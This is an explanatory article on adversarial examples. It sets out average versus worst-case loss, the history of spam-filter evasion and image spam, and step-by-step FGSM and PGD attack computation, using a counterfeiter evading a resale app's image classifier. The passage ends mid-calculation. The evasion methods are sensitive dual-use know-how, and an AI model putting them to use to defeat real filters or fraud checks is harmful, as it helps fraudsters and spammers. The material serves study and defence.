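# Adversarial examples and natural distribution shift: why retraining on new data does not stop a deliberate attack

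## Classifiers, changing data and deliberately chosen inputs

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning model err. *Adversarial Robustness*, a 2018 tutorial by Mądry and Kolter, shows a photo of a pig that an image model labels correctly. When a faint pattern of noise is added, the model labels the result an airliner with 99% confidence. Models also err without an attacker, because the inputs they receive drift away from the data they were trained on. The standard remedy for drift is to retrain the model on newer data, but retraining does very little against a deliberate attack. Much of the reason follows from how the two problems are defined.

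In an imaginary resale app, a model files each seller's photo under one of a few classes: water bottle, wine bottle, backpack or handbag. The company retrains the model every month on recent photos that its staff have labelled. Each autumn, new phones come out with different lenses and image processing, so the same handbag looks a little sharper or warmer in photos than it did in August. The company sends everything filed under a bag class to a human checker and lets items filed as bottles through unchecked. One seller of counterfeit handbags therefore alters photos until the model files the handbags as bottles, while buyers still see handbags.

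### What training does, and what a test score assumes

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. An image input is a list of numbers, one brightness value per colour per pixel, so even a small photo 224 pixels square is a list of 150,528 numbers. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) describes two steps in building a classifier. Engineers first choose an architecture, which is a family of functions with adjustable numbers called parameters. They then set the parameters so that the prediction error is small over a large collection of inputs whose classes they know. The resulting classifier divides the space of all possible inputs into regions, one for each class. The boundaries between these regions are only roughly right, because the examples are few compared with the size of the space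 and the optimisation is imperfect.

Training measures error with a loss, a number that is small when the model gives high probability to the correct class. For neural networks, the loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. A handbag photo that gets probability 0.9 for "handbag" has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gets 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Training takes a small batch of photos, calculates whether to raise or lower each parameter to reduce the batch's average loss, changes the parameters slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times.

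The company then tests the model on labelled photos that it kept out of training. Suppose the model gets 1,940 of 2,000 right. Its clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs that it classifies correctly, is 97%, with a sampling error of about 0.4 of a percentage point. This is a good forecast for next month as long as next month's photos come from the same process as the test photos. The training distribution describes that process by giving the probability of each possible pair of photo and label. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, states the textbook assumption that all training and test examples come from an identical distribution and are independent of one another, but an attacker can break both parts of this assumption.

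### Two ways for the inputs to change

Natural distribution shift is a change in a model's inputs that nobody made in order to fool it. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot give the example of a different camera. People's snapshots also differ from the tidy pictures in research datasets. When Goodfellow photographed an apple in a mesh bag with his phone, a state-of-the-art vision model tagged the picture only as "material". His family weren't sure it was an apple either, but they could tell it was fruit. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out in its series *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that a network trained on black-and-white photos of cats and dogs will probably cope with colour photos, but that people cannot always tell which inputs will look different to a model.

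The phone maker designed the new lens without looking at the app's parameters, but the counterfeiter's photos depend on the model. *Lecture 18* (2022) of Berkeley's deep learning course CS 182/282A still classes adversarial examples as a form of distribution shift, though one that is "harmful by definition" and keeps evolving against the best defences. That seems right. Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters. New phones replace the old distribution $\mathcal{D}$ with a new one, $\mathcal{D}'$, which stays the same while the company retrains. The attacker's inputs follow a distribution $\mathcal{A}_\theta$, which changes when the company changes $\theta$.

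The altered photos may look ordinary to a person, but they would almost never arise on their own. Mądry and Kolter call adversarial noise a "needle in a haystack". Suppose, as a simplification, that the score for "bottle" is a weighted sum of the 150,528 pixel values, with weights of equal size, and that every value may move up or down by the same tiny amount. If the attacker chooses each direction to match the sign of the weight, the effects add up. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel, and the typical change in the score is about 390 times smaller. A random change with even a tenth of the attacker's effect would be about 39 standard deviations from the mean. Real networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot note that many of them respond very nearly linearly to their input.

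So errors of this kind add almost nothing to the average error on ordinary photos, and a test set will not contain them. The blog post *Thoughts on “Adversarial examples in the physical world”* (2016) reports Goodfellow's conclusion that they are unlikely to occur naturally and matter where somebody is really trying to fool the system.

An attacker may not need a specially crafted input. Suppose a classifier assigns 3% of ordinary handbag photos to a bottle class. The counterfeiter takes photos until one is misclassified, which needs 33 attempts on average, and then uploads that photo with every listing. Goodfellow calls this a "test set attack". Only the photo's frequency is unusual, and this repetition violates the independence half of the i.i.d. assumption. In *A Research Agenda* (2019), he argues that a lower error rate is no defence against an attacker who can do this, and that other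 mechanisms are necessary.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

Two quantities carry most of the argument about retraining. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set them side by side. Ordinary training tries to make the average loss small:

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a photo, $y$ its correct class, $L$ the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over photos and labels from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. For security against small changes, the relevant quantity is the average of the worst loss near each photo:

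$$\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The perturbation $\delta$ is the change that turns an ordinary input into an adversarial example, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. Usually $\mathcal{S}$ contains every $\delta$ that changes no pixel value by more than a limit $\varepsilon$, called the perturbation budget. A budget of 8/255 lets each pixel value change by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

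Since "no change" is always one of the allowed changes, $\rho(\theta)$ can never be smaller than $R(\theta)$, but a small $R(\theta)$ doesn't limit how large $\rho(\theta)$ can be. Suppose a model classifies 97 of 100 test photos correctly, but for 90 of those 97, some change within the budget produces a wrong answer. Its clean accuracy is 97%. Its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs it classifies correctly under every change within the budget, is 7%. A team that measures only clean accuracy can't tell how low the robust accuracy is.

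Nobody can try every $\delta$, so testers run strong attacks and count the photos that are still classified correctly. A better attack can only lower that count, so reported robust accuracies err on the high side. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, also stress that $\rho$ is still an average over the data distribution. It therefore measures robustness against an attacker who must start from a random photo, whereas the counterfeiter chooses which photo to start from.

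### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

A robust accuracy figure means little without a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The counterfeiter wants a handbag classified as a bottle, and "backpack" would not help because backpacks also go to the checker. Security researchers call an attack targeted if the attacker needs a particular wrong answer, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

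Gilmer and colleagues list five cases for what the attacker can do to an input, from making changes no human could detect to supplying any input at all. The counterfeiter belongs in the category they call content-preserving, because buyers must recognise the handbag but will tolerate a strange background or a crooked frame. Pirates who stream pay-per-view boxing are in much the same position, since their viewers will tolerate a cropped picture or a re-filmed television screen. In every case, the attacker may not change the true class. If the seller photographs a bottle instead of the handbag, a classifier that answers "bottle" has made no mistake.

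*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) gives the US standards institute NIST's current terms for how much an attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture, training data and parameters. This is a strong assumption, made mainly to test a system against the worst case. It is more realistic for an app whose model runs on the phone, because the parameters are then on the attacker's own device. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the answers. Grey-box attackers fall in between and might, for instance, know the architecture but not the parameters. Goodfellow complains that authors use "black box" inconsistently, and it matters whether the attacker sees probabilities or only the winning class, and how many queries the company allows before it notices.

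Keeping the classifier secret gives limited protection, because an adversarial example made for one model can also fool another, which is called transfer. The counterfeiter can train a private imitation of the app's classifier, make adversarial examples that fool the imitation, and upload them to the app.

### A dispute over the definition

Researchers disagree about what counts as an adversarial example. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) is the source of the definition by intent, which covers any input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Gilmer and colleagues adopt this definition. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot also trace the name to the adversary who generates the input, although the attacks they describe search for inputs that look very similar to a legitimate one. A narrower usage, which dates from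 the 2013 discovery of adversarial examples in deep networks, requires that the input be only slightly changed. Mądry and colleagues write of inputs "almost indistinguishable from natural data" that the network gets wrong.

Goodfellow, who coined the term and at first used it in the narrow sense, now prefers the wide one. He counts the apple in the mesh bag because he deliberately searched for a context that would fool the model. He also wants to count failed attempts. If only successes qualified, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition, and nobody could compare two defences. Vassilev and colleagues include only successes, defining an adversarial example in their glossary as a modified test sample that induces misclassification or misbehaviour.

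Gilmer and colleagues consider the narrow definition itself a security problem. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable and did not find a compelling example. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign, for instance, can knock it over. They also tested a network that Mądry's group had trained to read handwritten digits, which had kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks in that group's tests. When the attacker could change the background pixels freely while leaving the digit readable, accuracy fell to zero. Drawing random lines across the image also fooled the network, after a median of six queries. They also collected tweets from people who had fooled "Not Hotdog", an app that decides whether a photo shows a hot dog, with ordinary or mildly staged pictures, including one of a dachshund in a hot dog costume.

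The main argument for studying small perturbations is that they make models easier to score. Scoring a model on a new input requires knowing the right answer. If the change to a photo is small enough, the altered photo keeps the original's label and a computer can do the scoring. Goodfellow defends the small-perturbation game on these grounds as basic research, but says it does not model real attacks. In the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, which he co-authored, he dissents from the view that a model with more errors in total must be easier to attack. He argues there that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models.

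For anyone running an app, the definition by intent is the better one, since the counterfeiter will not stay within a perturbation budget of 8/255. Under that definition, though, whether a photo is adversarial no longer depends on the photo alone. An honest shopper could have taken the same picture of the apple in the bag, and it would then have been an ordinary hard case. The needle-in-a-haystack argument therefore applies much less to mistakes that an attacker finds by trial and error than to computed perturbations.

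### Three kinds of retraining

"Retraining" can mean three different procedures, and each gives the counterfeiter a different problem.

Fresh-data retraining means training the model again on newly collected ordinary data, as the app does every month. It lowers the average loss on $\mathcal{D}'$, the distribution that now includes the new phones, but its objective does not include the worst-case quantity $\rho$.

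Retraining on recorded attacks means training again on data that includes attacks already seen. If the checkers have caught 500 of the counterfeiter's photos, for example, the company labels them "handbag" and adds them to the training set. Gilmer and colleagues explain that any attack procedure that does not depend on the defender's model amounts to a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can learn. So Goodfellow expects the defender usually to win if the attacker has to move first. But the counterfeiter can move again after the update. A replayed attack is an adversarial example made for an old version of the model and used unchanged on the new one. A recomputed attack is made afresh for the new version, and the 500 photos contain no examples of it.

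In adversarial training, the training program computes new attacks on the current model at every step, gives them their correct labels and trains on them. OpenAI calls it a brute force solution. It is the only one of these procedures that works directly on $\rho(\theta)$, because the attack carries out the maximisation inside the formula and the parameter update then lowers the result. That result is the worst loss over the particular set $\mathcal{S}$ that the engineers chose, and CS 182/282A warns that models are far less robust to kinds of attack they have not trained against. For example, a model trained against changes of 8/255 per pixel has not been trained against a seller who swaps the background.

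## How the study of worst-case inputs began

Researchers who worked on spam filters were already studying much the same problem as adversarial examples in 2004, when one group explained why the usual methods for handling drifting data do not solve it. Many accounts date the study of adversarial examples to nearly ten years later, when a paper on deep neural networks appeared in December 2013. Shalizi (2014), in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, calls it the first paper on the subject.

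### Spam filters as the first targets

Many spam filters of the early 2000s were naive Bayes classifiers. Such a filter counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and then scores a new message $x$ by adding up the evidence from its words:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid x)}{P(\text{legitimate}\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})}+\sum_i\log\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid\text{legitimate})}$$

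Here $x_i$ records whether word $i$ appears. The filter blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose "free" appears in 20% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail, while "seminar" appears in 0.1% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail. "Free" then adds about 2.3 to the score and "seminar" subtracts about 3.9, so a spammer can more than cancel the effect of "free" by adding "seminar".

In December 2002 the programmer Paul Graham, who had popularised these filters, argued that spammers could not exploit this. The most innocent words are the names of a person's friends and the jargon of their job, which differ for every recipient, and he thought spammers had no way to discover them. John Graham-Cumming, of the POPFile filter project, described a way in a talk at MIT in 2004. Graham-Cumming (2006) recounts in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* that when he added random words to a spam message,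 only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. He then sent 10,000 such messages to a single user, each with a hidden remote image that reported back if the message arrived, and trained a second Bayesian filter on the results. The second filter found a small set of words that could get spam past the first. He considered the attack impractical, because an email program that blocks remote images cuts off the feedback. The result still weakens Graham's argument considerably, because it shows that the words can be learned from the filter's decisions.

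Later that year, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described the contest as a game. Every change to a message costs the spammer something, and every spam message that gets through earns something. The spammer's best move is to find the cheapest altered message $x'$ that the filter $C$ accepts:

$$\min_{x'} W(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x')=\text{legitimate}$$

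$W$ is the total cost of the changes. If the cheapest version costs more than a success is worth, the spammer does not change the message.

They tested this on mail from a linguistics discussion list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. A filter designed to account for the spammer's calculation missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. This result depends on the generous assumptions that each side knows the other's costs, that the spammer knows the original filter exactly, and that the spammer doesn't know the filter has changed.

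Dalvi and colleagues also explained how this problem differs from natural shift. They wrote that learning methods for drifting data let the data change over time but "do not allow this change to be a function of the classifier itself". In a small comparison, a naive Bayes filter trained on the linguistics list did only marginally worse on a quite different collection of email than a filter trained on that collection. Naive Bayes failed completely, however, against an attack that used 20 well-chosen words.

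When both the spammer and the filter could keep adapting, the filter's performance swung between two levels for as long as the simulation ran. The spammer added the words that the filter rated least spam-like, the filter learned from the new spam to treat those words as signs of spam, and the spammer switched to others. Once the old words had dropped out of spam, the filter learned to treat them as signs of legitimate mail again, and the spammer went back to them.

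In *Adversarial Learning*, Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek (2005) dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter. Their attacker can only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. They proved that, for filters that add up word weights, this attacker can use a manageable number of tests (polynomial in the number of features) to find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. In trials on filters trained with 500,000 Hotmail messages, more than half of the attacks came within 17% of the minimum.

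In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how many words an attacker must add to spam to get it past a filter. They compared naive Bayes with a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights but chooses them to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. An attacker with no access to the filter could get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes by adding 112 words, and past the maximum entropy filter by adding 149. An attacker who could send between 60,000 and 70,000 test messages needed only 29 and 9 words, respectively. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam on ordinary mail, but it relied more heavily on a few strongly weighted words, so an attacker who found those words needed to add very few.

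Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. Their strongest attack cut the amount of spam blocked by 87% for a naive Bayes filter and by more than 99% for a maximum entropy filter. After they retrained both filters on attacked messages, the filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. The test after retraining appears to have reused the word lists found against the old filters, so it would show only that retraining stops replayed attacks. Lowd and Meek acknowledged that they "assume (and hope!)" a company can retrain its filter faster than spammers can find new words, and *Adversarial Learning* ends with the question of whether the knowledge to defeat a classifier today will be of any use tomorrow.

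Retraining can also help the attacker. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, sorted attacks by whether they alter the training data or only probe the finished model. They noted that a model that keeps learning can follow long-term changes in its data, but an adversary can then influence how it changes. Graham-Cumming had just tried a crude version of such an attack. He sent 341,700 extra spam messages, each containing one made-up word, to a filter that retrained itself on every message it classified. This diluted the filter's statistics, and the share of ordinary spam that it caught fell from 99.8% to under 97%. Only 101 more messages got through, too few to justify a spammer's effort, but a resale app that retrains on its users' photos is exposed to the same kind of attack.

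### The contest over image spam

These papers simulated spammers, but real spammers had meanwhile begun avoiding word statistics altogether by sending the text as a picture. Graham-Cumming included the trick in his catalogue of spammers' tricks in January 2003, although Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, date it to 2005. The volume of image spam grew later. According to figures from the email security company IronPort, cited by Graham-Cumming (2006) in *The rise and rise of image-based spam*, images made up 1% of spam in June 2005 and 16% a year later.

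In early 2006, developers announced plug-ins for the open-source filter SpamAssassin that used optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads text in images. Around the same time, spammers began to cut their images into random rectangles that the email program put back together, and to draw random lines through the words. They also scattered random pixels over the images, which defeated filters that recognised known spam images by a digital fingerprint. By August, spammers were sending animations in which frames of pure noise flashed before and after the one frame that carried the message. A filter could beat this by picking the frame that stayed on screen longest, so spammers split the message's pixels between two transparent frames, neither readable on its own. The plug-in's developers then merged the frames before reading them.

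The spammers' one firm constraint was that people had to be able to read the advertisement. Some tried fonts that OCR could hardly decipher, but recipients struggled to read them too, and the trick seems to have died out for that reason.

Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2007), in *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, measured how well such tricks worked. They took 1,779 real spam emails and replaced the attached pictures with their own, in which they obscured the text using three spammers' methods at ten strengths, always keeping it readable for people. SpamAssassin's OCR plug-in recognised every picture when the text was clear. At full strength, two of the methods stopped it recognising any, while the third left about 66% recognised. The plug-in is only one part of SpamAssassin, which adds up points from many rules, including checks of the sender against internet blacklists,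 and by default blocks a message that scores more than 5. The plug-in contributes only 3 points. With its best settings, SpamAssassin still caught between 75% and 90% of the spam when the plug-in had failed completely.

*Image Spam Filtering by Content Obscuring Detection* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2007) proposed looking for signs that spammers had obscured the text in an image, instead of trying to read the text. Image spam fell from a peak of 40% of all spam in the first quarter of 2007 to 15.6% in one week of May, according to figures from the security vendor Marshal in techpartner.news' *The end of image spam* (2007). A director at Marshal thought better filters might be the reason, but wasn't sure that the technique was finished. Spammers also used sound files. Virus Bulletin's *Spam Bulletin* (2007) reports that one firm counted 15 million spam messages with MP3 files that October.

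Biggio and Roli call this a reactive arms race, in which each side responds to the other's last move. They recommend that designers simulate attacks on their own system before releasing it. Reactive defence did help, since filters stopped most image spam and spammers had to keep finding new tricks. But each defence came after the attack it addressed, and the same is true of retraining on recorded attacks.

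### Attacks computed with gradients

Spammers devised their image tricks by hand. Dalvi and colleagues could compute the best attack on naive Bayes because each word affects the score independently of the others. In a nonlinear classifier, such as a neural network, the effect of one change depends on the rest of the input. As late as 2013, many researchers hoped that this would make such models hard to fool.

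In September 2013, Battista Biggio and seven colleagues published *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*. Their attack uses the gradient of the classifier's score, a list of numbers that tells how fast the score rises or falls as each feature of the input changes. The attacker takes a small step in the direction that moves the score fastest toward a harmless classification, recalculates the gradient, and repeats this while staying within a fixed distance of the original input. The gradient accounts for the interactions between features near the current input, so the method works on any classifier whose score changes smoothly.

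They attacked neural networks and support vector machines (a type of classifier then very popular) that detected malicious PDF files from counts of certain keywords. The attack could only add keywords, because removing parts of a file might have stopped the malicious code from working. They also made a classifier mistake a handwritten 3 for a 7. Biggio and Roli credit this work with first showing that an attack computed on one kind of classifier can transfer to another.

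### The discovery in deep networks

The paper that many accounts treat as the beginning appeared three months later and came from a different kind of research, into what deep networks learn. Earlier researchers had tried to interpret single units in a network by collecting the images that activated each unit most, and had found, for instance, a unit that responded to a certain pen stroke. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that random combinations of units gave groups of images that looked just as meaningful. The second half of the paper is about stability, or how much an image must change before the network classifies it differently.

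They wrote this as an optimisation problem. For an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, a classifier $f$, and a wrong class $t$ chosen in advance, find the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that produces the wrong answer:

$$\min_{\delta}\|\delta\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+\delta)=t,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^m$$

The size $\|\delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large network, so the researchers used a standard optimisation routine to find a good approximation.

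The most famous result concerns AlexNet, whose success at classifying photos had made deep learning prominent in 2012. Szegedy and colleagues picked photos at random, without discarding any failures, and altered each one until AlexNet classified it as an ostrich. Over 64 examples, the typical change was 0.0065 per pixel value, or less than two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. For every network and image they tried, they found an adversarial example that people could hardly tell from the original.

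Their experiments on handwritten digits show that the direction of a change matters far more than its size. One small network misclassified 1.54% of ordinary test digits. Computed changes with an average size of 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy to zero. Random noise more than four times as large produced an error rate of only 4.3%. Even when the noise had a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hard for people to read, 51% of the images were still labeled correctly. Some of the computed changes also fooled networks trained on entirely separate images.

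Spam researchers would not have been surprised that somebody could fool a classifier. But a spammer who adds 29 words visibly changes the message, while the altered photos looked the same as before. AlexNet was also among the best image classifiers in the world, whereas nobody thought that a word-counting filter understood email. The result also contradicted an assumption that researchers had rarely thought to test, that a model which generalises well to new photos must also be right about tiny variations of a photo it already classifies correctly. Szegedy and colleagues had expected this themselves, reasoning that a small perturbation cannot change what an object is.

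"Intriguing properties of neural networks" suggested how a network could do so well on test images when an error lay right beside each one. Its explanation was an early form of the needle-in-a-haystack argument. Adversarial examples are so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet there is one close to virtually every test image. The paper compared them to the rational numbers. A number picked at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being rational, although there are rational numbers as close to it as anyone likes.

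The comparison cannot be literally true. A network's scores change continuously with the input, so if an image is clearly on the wrong side of a boundary, everything very close to it is too. The errors therefore fill small regions, whereas each rational number is a single point. Their experiments do support the claim that an error lies near almost every image. They did not measure how improbable such errors are, and said they lacked a deep understanding of how often the errors occur. The guess fits the digit experiment, where random noise seldom produced an error but the optimisation produced one every time.

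### The dispute over the starting date

Biggio and Roli date the field's first work to 2004 and call it a misconception that the field began in 2014, when the work of Szegedy and colleagues began to attract wide attention. They also mention an even earlier study in which researchers fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingers made from plastic-like materials. A workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments took place in 2007. Huang, Joseph and colleagues already called the field "adversarial machine learning" in a paper that grew out of a 2010 talk. Biggio and Roli believe that deep-network researchers had been rediscovering things that security researchers knew well.

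The problem that Szegedy and colleagues posed in 2013 is mathematically the same as the spammer's problem from 2004, with the cost of the changes replaced by the size of the perturbation and "legitimate" replaced by "ostrich". None of their 13 references is to the work on spam filters, and the two groups seem to have known little of each other. In November 2014, Shalizi suggested in his notes that someone should try the same thing on a support vector machine, which Biggio's group had done more than a year before.

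Linear models can have the same weakness as deep networks. In the paper that reported the discovery, Szegedy and colleagues also attacked a linear classifier of digits, which had no hidden layers. The average change needed to bring its accuracy to zero was 0.062 per pixel, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with hidden layers.

December 2013 can still reasonably be treated as a beginning of some kind. Earlier researchers had assumed an attacker and asked how to keep a filter useful. Szegedy and colleagues studied models that seemed to work very well on a task where nobody was attacking them, and found that good average performance had hidden an error close to almost every input. Because ordinary training produced these errors, the discovery mattered to people who had no interest in spam. It also enlarged the field. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on the subject in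 the two years before their own.

The common claim is therefore wrong about the idea and the mathematics, but right about the evidence that persuaded most machine learning researchers to take the problem seriously. About a year after the discovery, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed that the networks were vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, and used this to compute an attack in a single step.

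## How an adversarial input is computed

The loss $L(\theta,x,y)$ depends on both the model's parameters $\theta$ and the photo $x$. Training changes the parameters to reduce the loss on a fixed set of photos, whereas an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the photo to increase the loss. For a neural network, one standard calculation gives the attacker a useful direction in which to change each pixel.

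### The gradient with respect to the input

That calculation produces a gradient. Biggio's group had used the gradient of a classifier's score. Here it is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with one entry per pixel value:

$$\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)=\Big(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_1},\dots,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_n}\Big)$$

If a pixel's entry in the gradient is 2, brightening that pixel by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 raises the loss by about 0.02. A negative entry means darkening the pixel raises the loss.

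An attacker can compute the whole gradient with backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, in one run forward through the network and one run back. Estimating it by changing each pixel value in turn and rerunning the model would take 150,528 extra runs for a photo 224 pixels square. Backpropagation starts at the loss and works backwards layer by layer, multiplying rates of change by the chain rule. Training uses the rates for the parameters, and an attacker extends the same calculation to the photo itself, which takes a line or two of code in standard software. The attacker needs a copy of the model to do this.

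### One step: the fast gradient sign method

For a small perturbation $\delta$, the gradient $g=\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)$ gives a linear approximation of the loss:

$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\approx L(\theta,x,y)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ limits each pixel value separately, so the attacker can make each term of the sum as large as possible without worrying about the others. The best choice is $+\varepsilon$ where the gradient entry is positive and $-\varepsilon$ where it is negative. This is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

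$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Only the signs of the gradient's entries matter. A pixel that hardly affects the loss still gets the full change, because the budget limits each pixel separately and changing one doesn't reduce how much the others can change. The attacker then clips any pixel value outside the valid range and runs the classifier on the result to check whether it makes a mistake, since the approximation does not guarantee one.

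The formula pushes the photo away from its correct class without choosing a wrong one. The counterfeiter needs a bottle, and therefore computes the loss for the label $t$ = "water bottle" and moves in the direction that lowers it:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x-\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,t)\big)$$

Goodfellow's group tried the untargeted version on MNIST, a standard collection of small handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, and a neural network got 89.4% wrong, giving its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. A budget of 0.25 is large, but people can still read the digits because they are almost pure black and white. Photos need much less. A budget of 0.007, about one brightness level out of 255, changed the answer that GoogLeNet, a leading photo classifier of the time, gave for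 one picture.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The one-step attack works only as well as its linear approximation, and the gradient can change before the attacker has used up the budget. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio observed this in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016), using 50,000 photos from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. One step halved the accuracy of Google's Inception v3 classifier even at the smallest budget they tried, 2/255. Raising the budget hardly changed the accuracy until about 32/255.

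They therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one. Mądry and colleagues added random starting points, studied the method closely and made it the standard attack under the name projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The attacker is climbing the loss, so "descent" refers to its negative.) One step is:

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{(k)},y)\big)\Big)$$

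Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ is the projection, which returns the photo to the set of allowed changes. The whole attack goes like this:

1. Add a random amount between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$ to every pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current photo.
3. Move every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient sign.
4. Set any pixel value that has left the budget or the valid range to the nearest allowed value.
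5. Repeat from the second step a fixed number of times, then start again from new random points and keep the most damaging result.

If a pixel's original brightness is 100 and the budget is 8, its allowed range is 92 to 108. With a step size of 2, a pixel that starts at 105 and has a positive gradient entry for two steps moves to 107 and then to 109, which the projection reduces to 108. By the next step the other pixels have moved too, and the sign of this pixel's gradient entry may have flipped. If it has, the pixel moves back to 106, a correction the one-step method cannot make.

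The budget $\varepsilon$ is part of the threat model and should depend on how much visible damage the attacker will tolerate. For CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photos in ten classes, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes 8/255 as the most common choice. The other settings determine how well the attack searches within the budget. A pixel that starts at one end of its allowed range has to travel $2\varepsilon$ to reach the other end, so the steps together should cover at least that distance. Very large steps make pixels jump from one end to the other and skip the values in between. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, a recent example of ordinary practice, Durgule (2026) attacked small pictures of clothing and found that the loss had levelled off before the twentieth step.

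| Attack | Images | Budget | Step size | Steps | Starting points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | ImageNet | 8/255 (also 2, 4 and 16) | 1/255 | 10 | the original photo |
| Mądry and colleagues | MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 or 100 | 1 or 20, random |
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 2/255 | 7 or 20 | random |
| Durgule | Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 or 0.2 | a quarter of the budget | 20 | 3, random |

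These choices matter most against a defended model. Mądry's group attacked a digit classifier that they had trained on attacks. Its accuracy was 95.6% against the one-step method, 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 random starts. The gap was wider on their CIFAR-10 network, which had 56.1% accuracy after one step and 45.8% after 20. An ordinary network reported by Salvatore's group classified 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test photos correctly, but its robust accuracy was 0% at 8/255 under a standard set of strong attacks.

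To test whether a better search could find a much higher loss, Mądry's group started PGD from 100,000 random points for each of a handful of images. The attacks ended at many points that were far apart but had very similar losses. The group conjectured that no other attack that uses only gradients will do significantly better. They acknowledged that this cannot rule out a rare, isolated input with a much higher loss, so a failed PGD attack is good evidence of robustness but not proof.

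### A linear example

A linear classifier shows in plain numbers why so small a change can do so much. Suppose it takes CIFAR-sized photos, which have 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, and computes the score

$$s(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{3072}w_i x_i+b$$

The classifier outputs "handbag" if the score is positive and "bottle" if it is negative. Every weight $w_i$ is either +0.01 or −0.01. One handbag photo scores 0.5, which is its margin, the amount the score must fall before the output changes. Changing a single pixel value, even from black to full brightness, moves the score by at most 0.01.

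With a budget of 8/255, the attacker lowers every pixel value that has a positive weight and raises every one that has a negative weight. All 3,072 effects then point the same way:

$$3072\times0.01\times\frac{8}{255}\approx0.96$$

The score drops from 0.5 to about −0.46, and the classifier answers "bottle". A budget of just over 4/255 would have been enough.

Now let a coin toss decide whether each pixel value goes up or down by 8/255. The effects mostly cancel, and the average shift is zero. Its typical size (the root mean square) follows from the rule that the variances of independent effects add up:

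$$\sqrt{3072}\times0.01\times\frac{8}{255}\approx0.017$$

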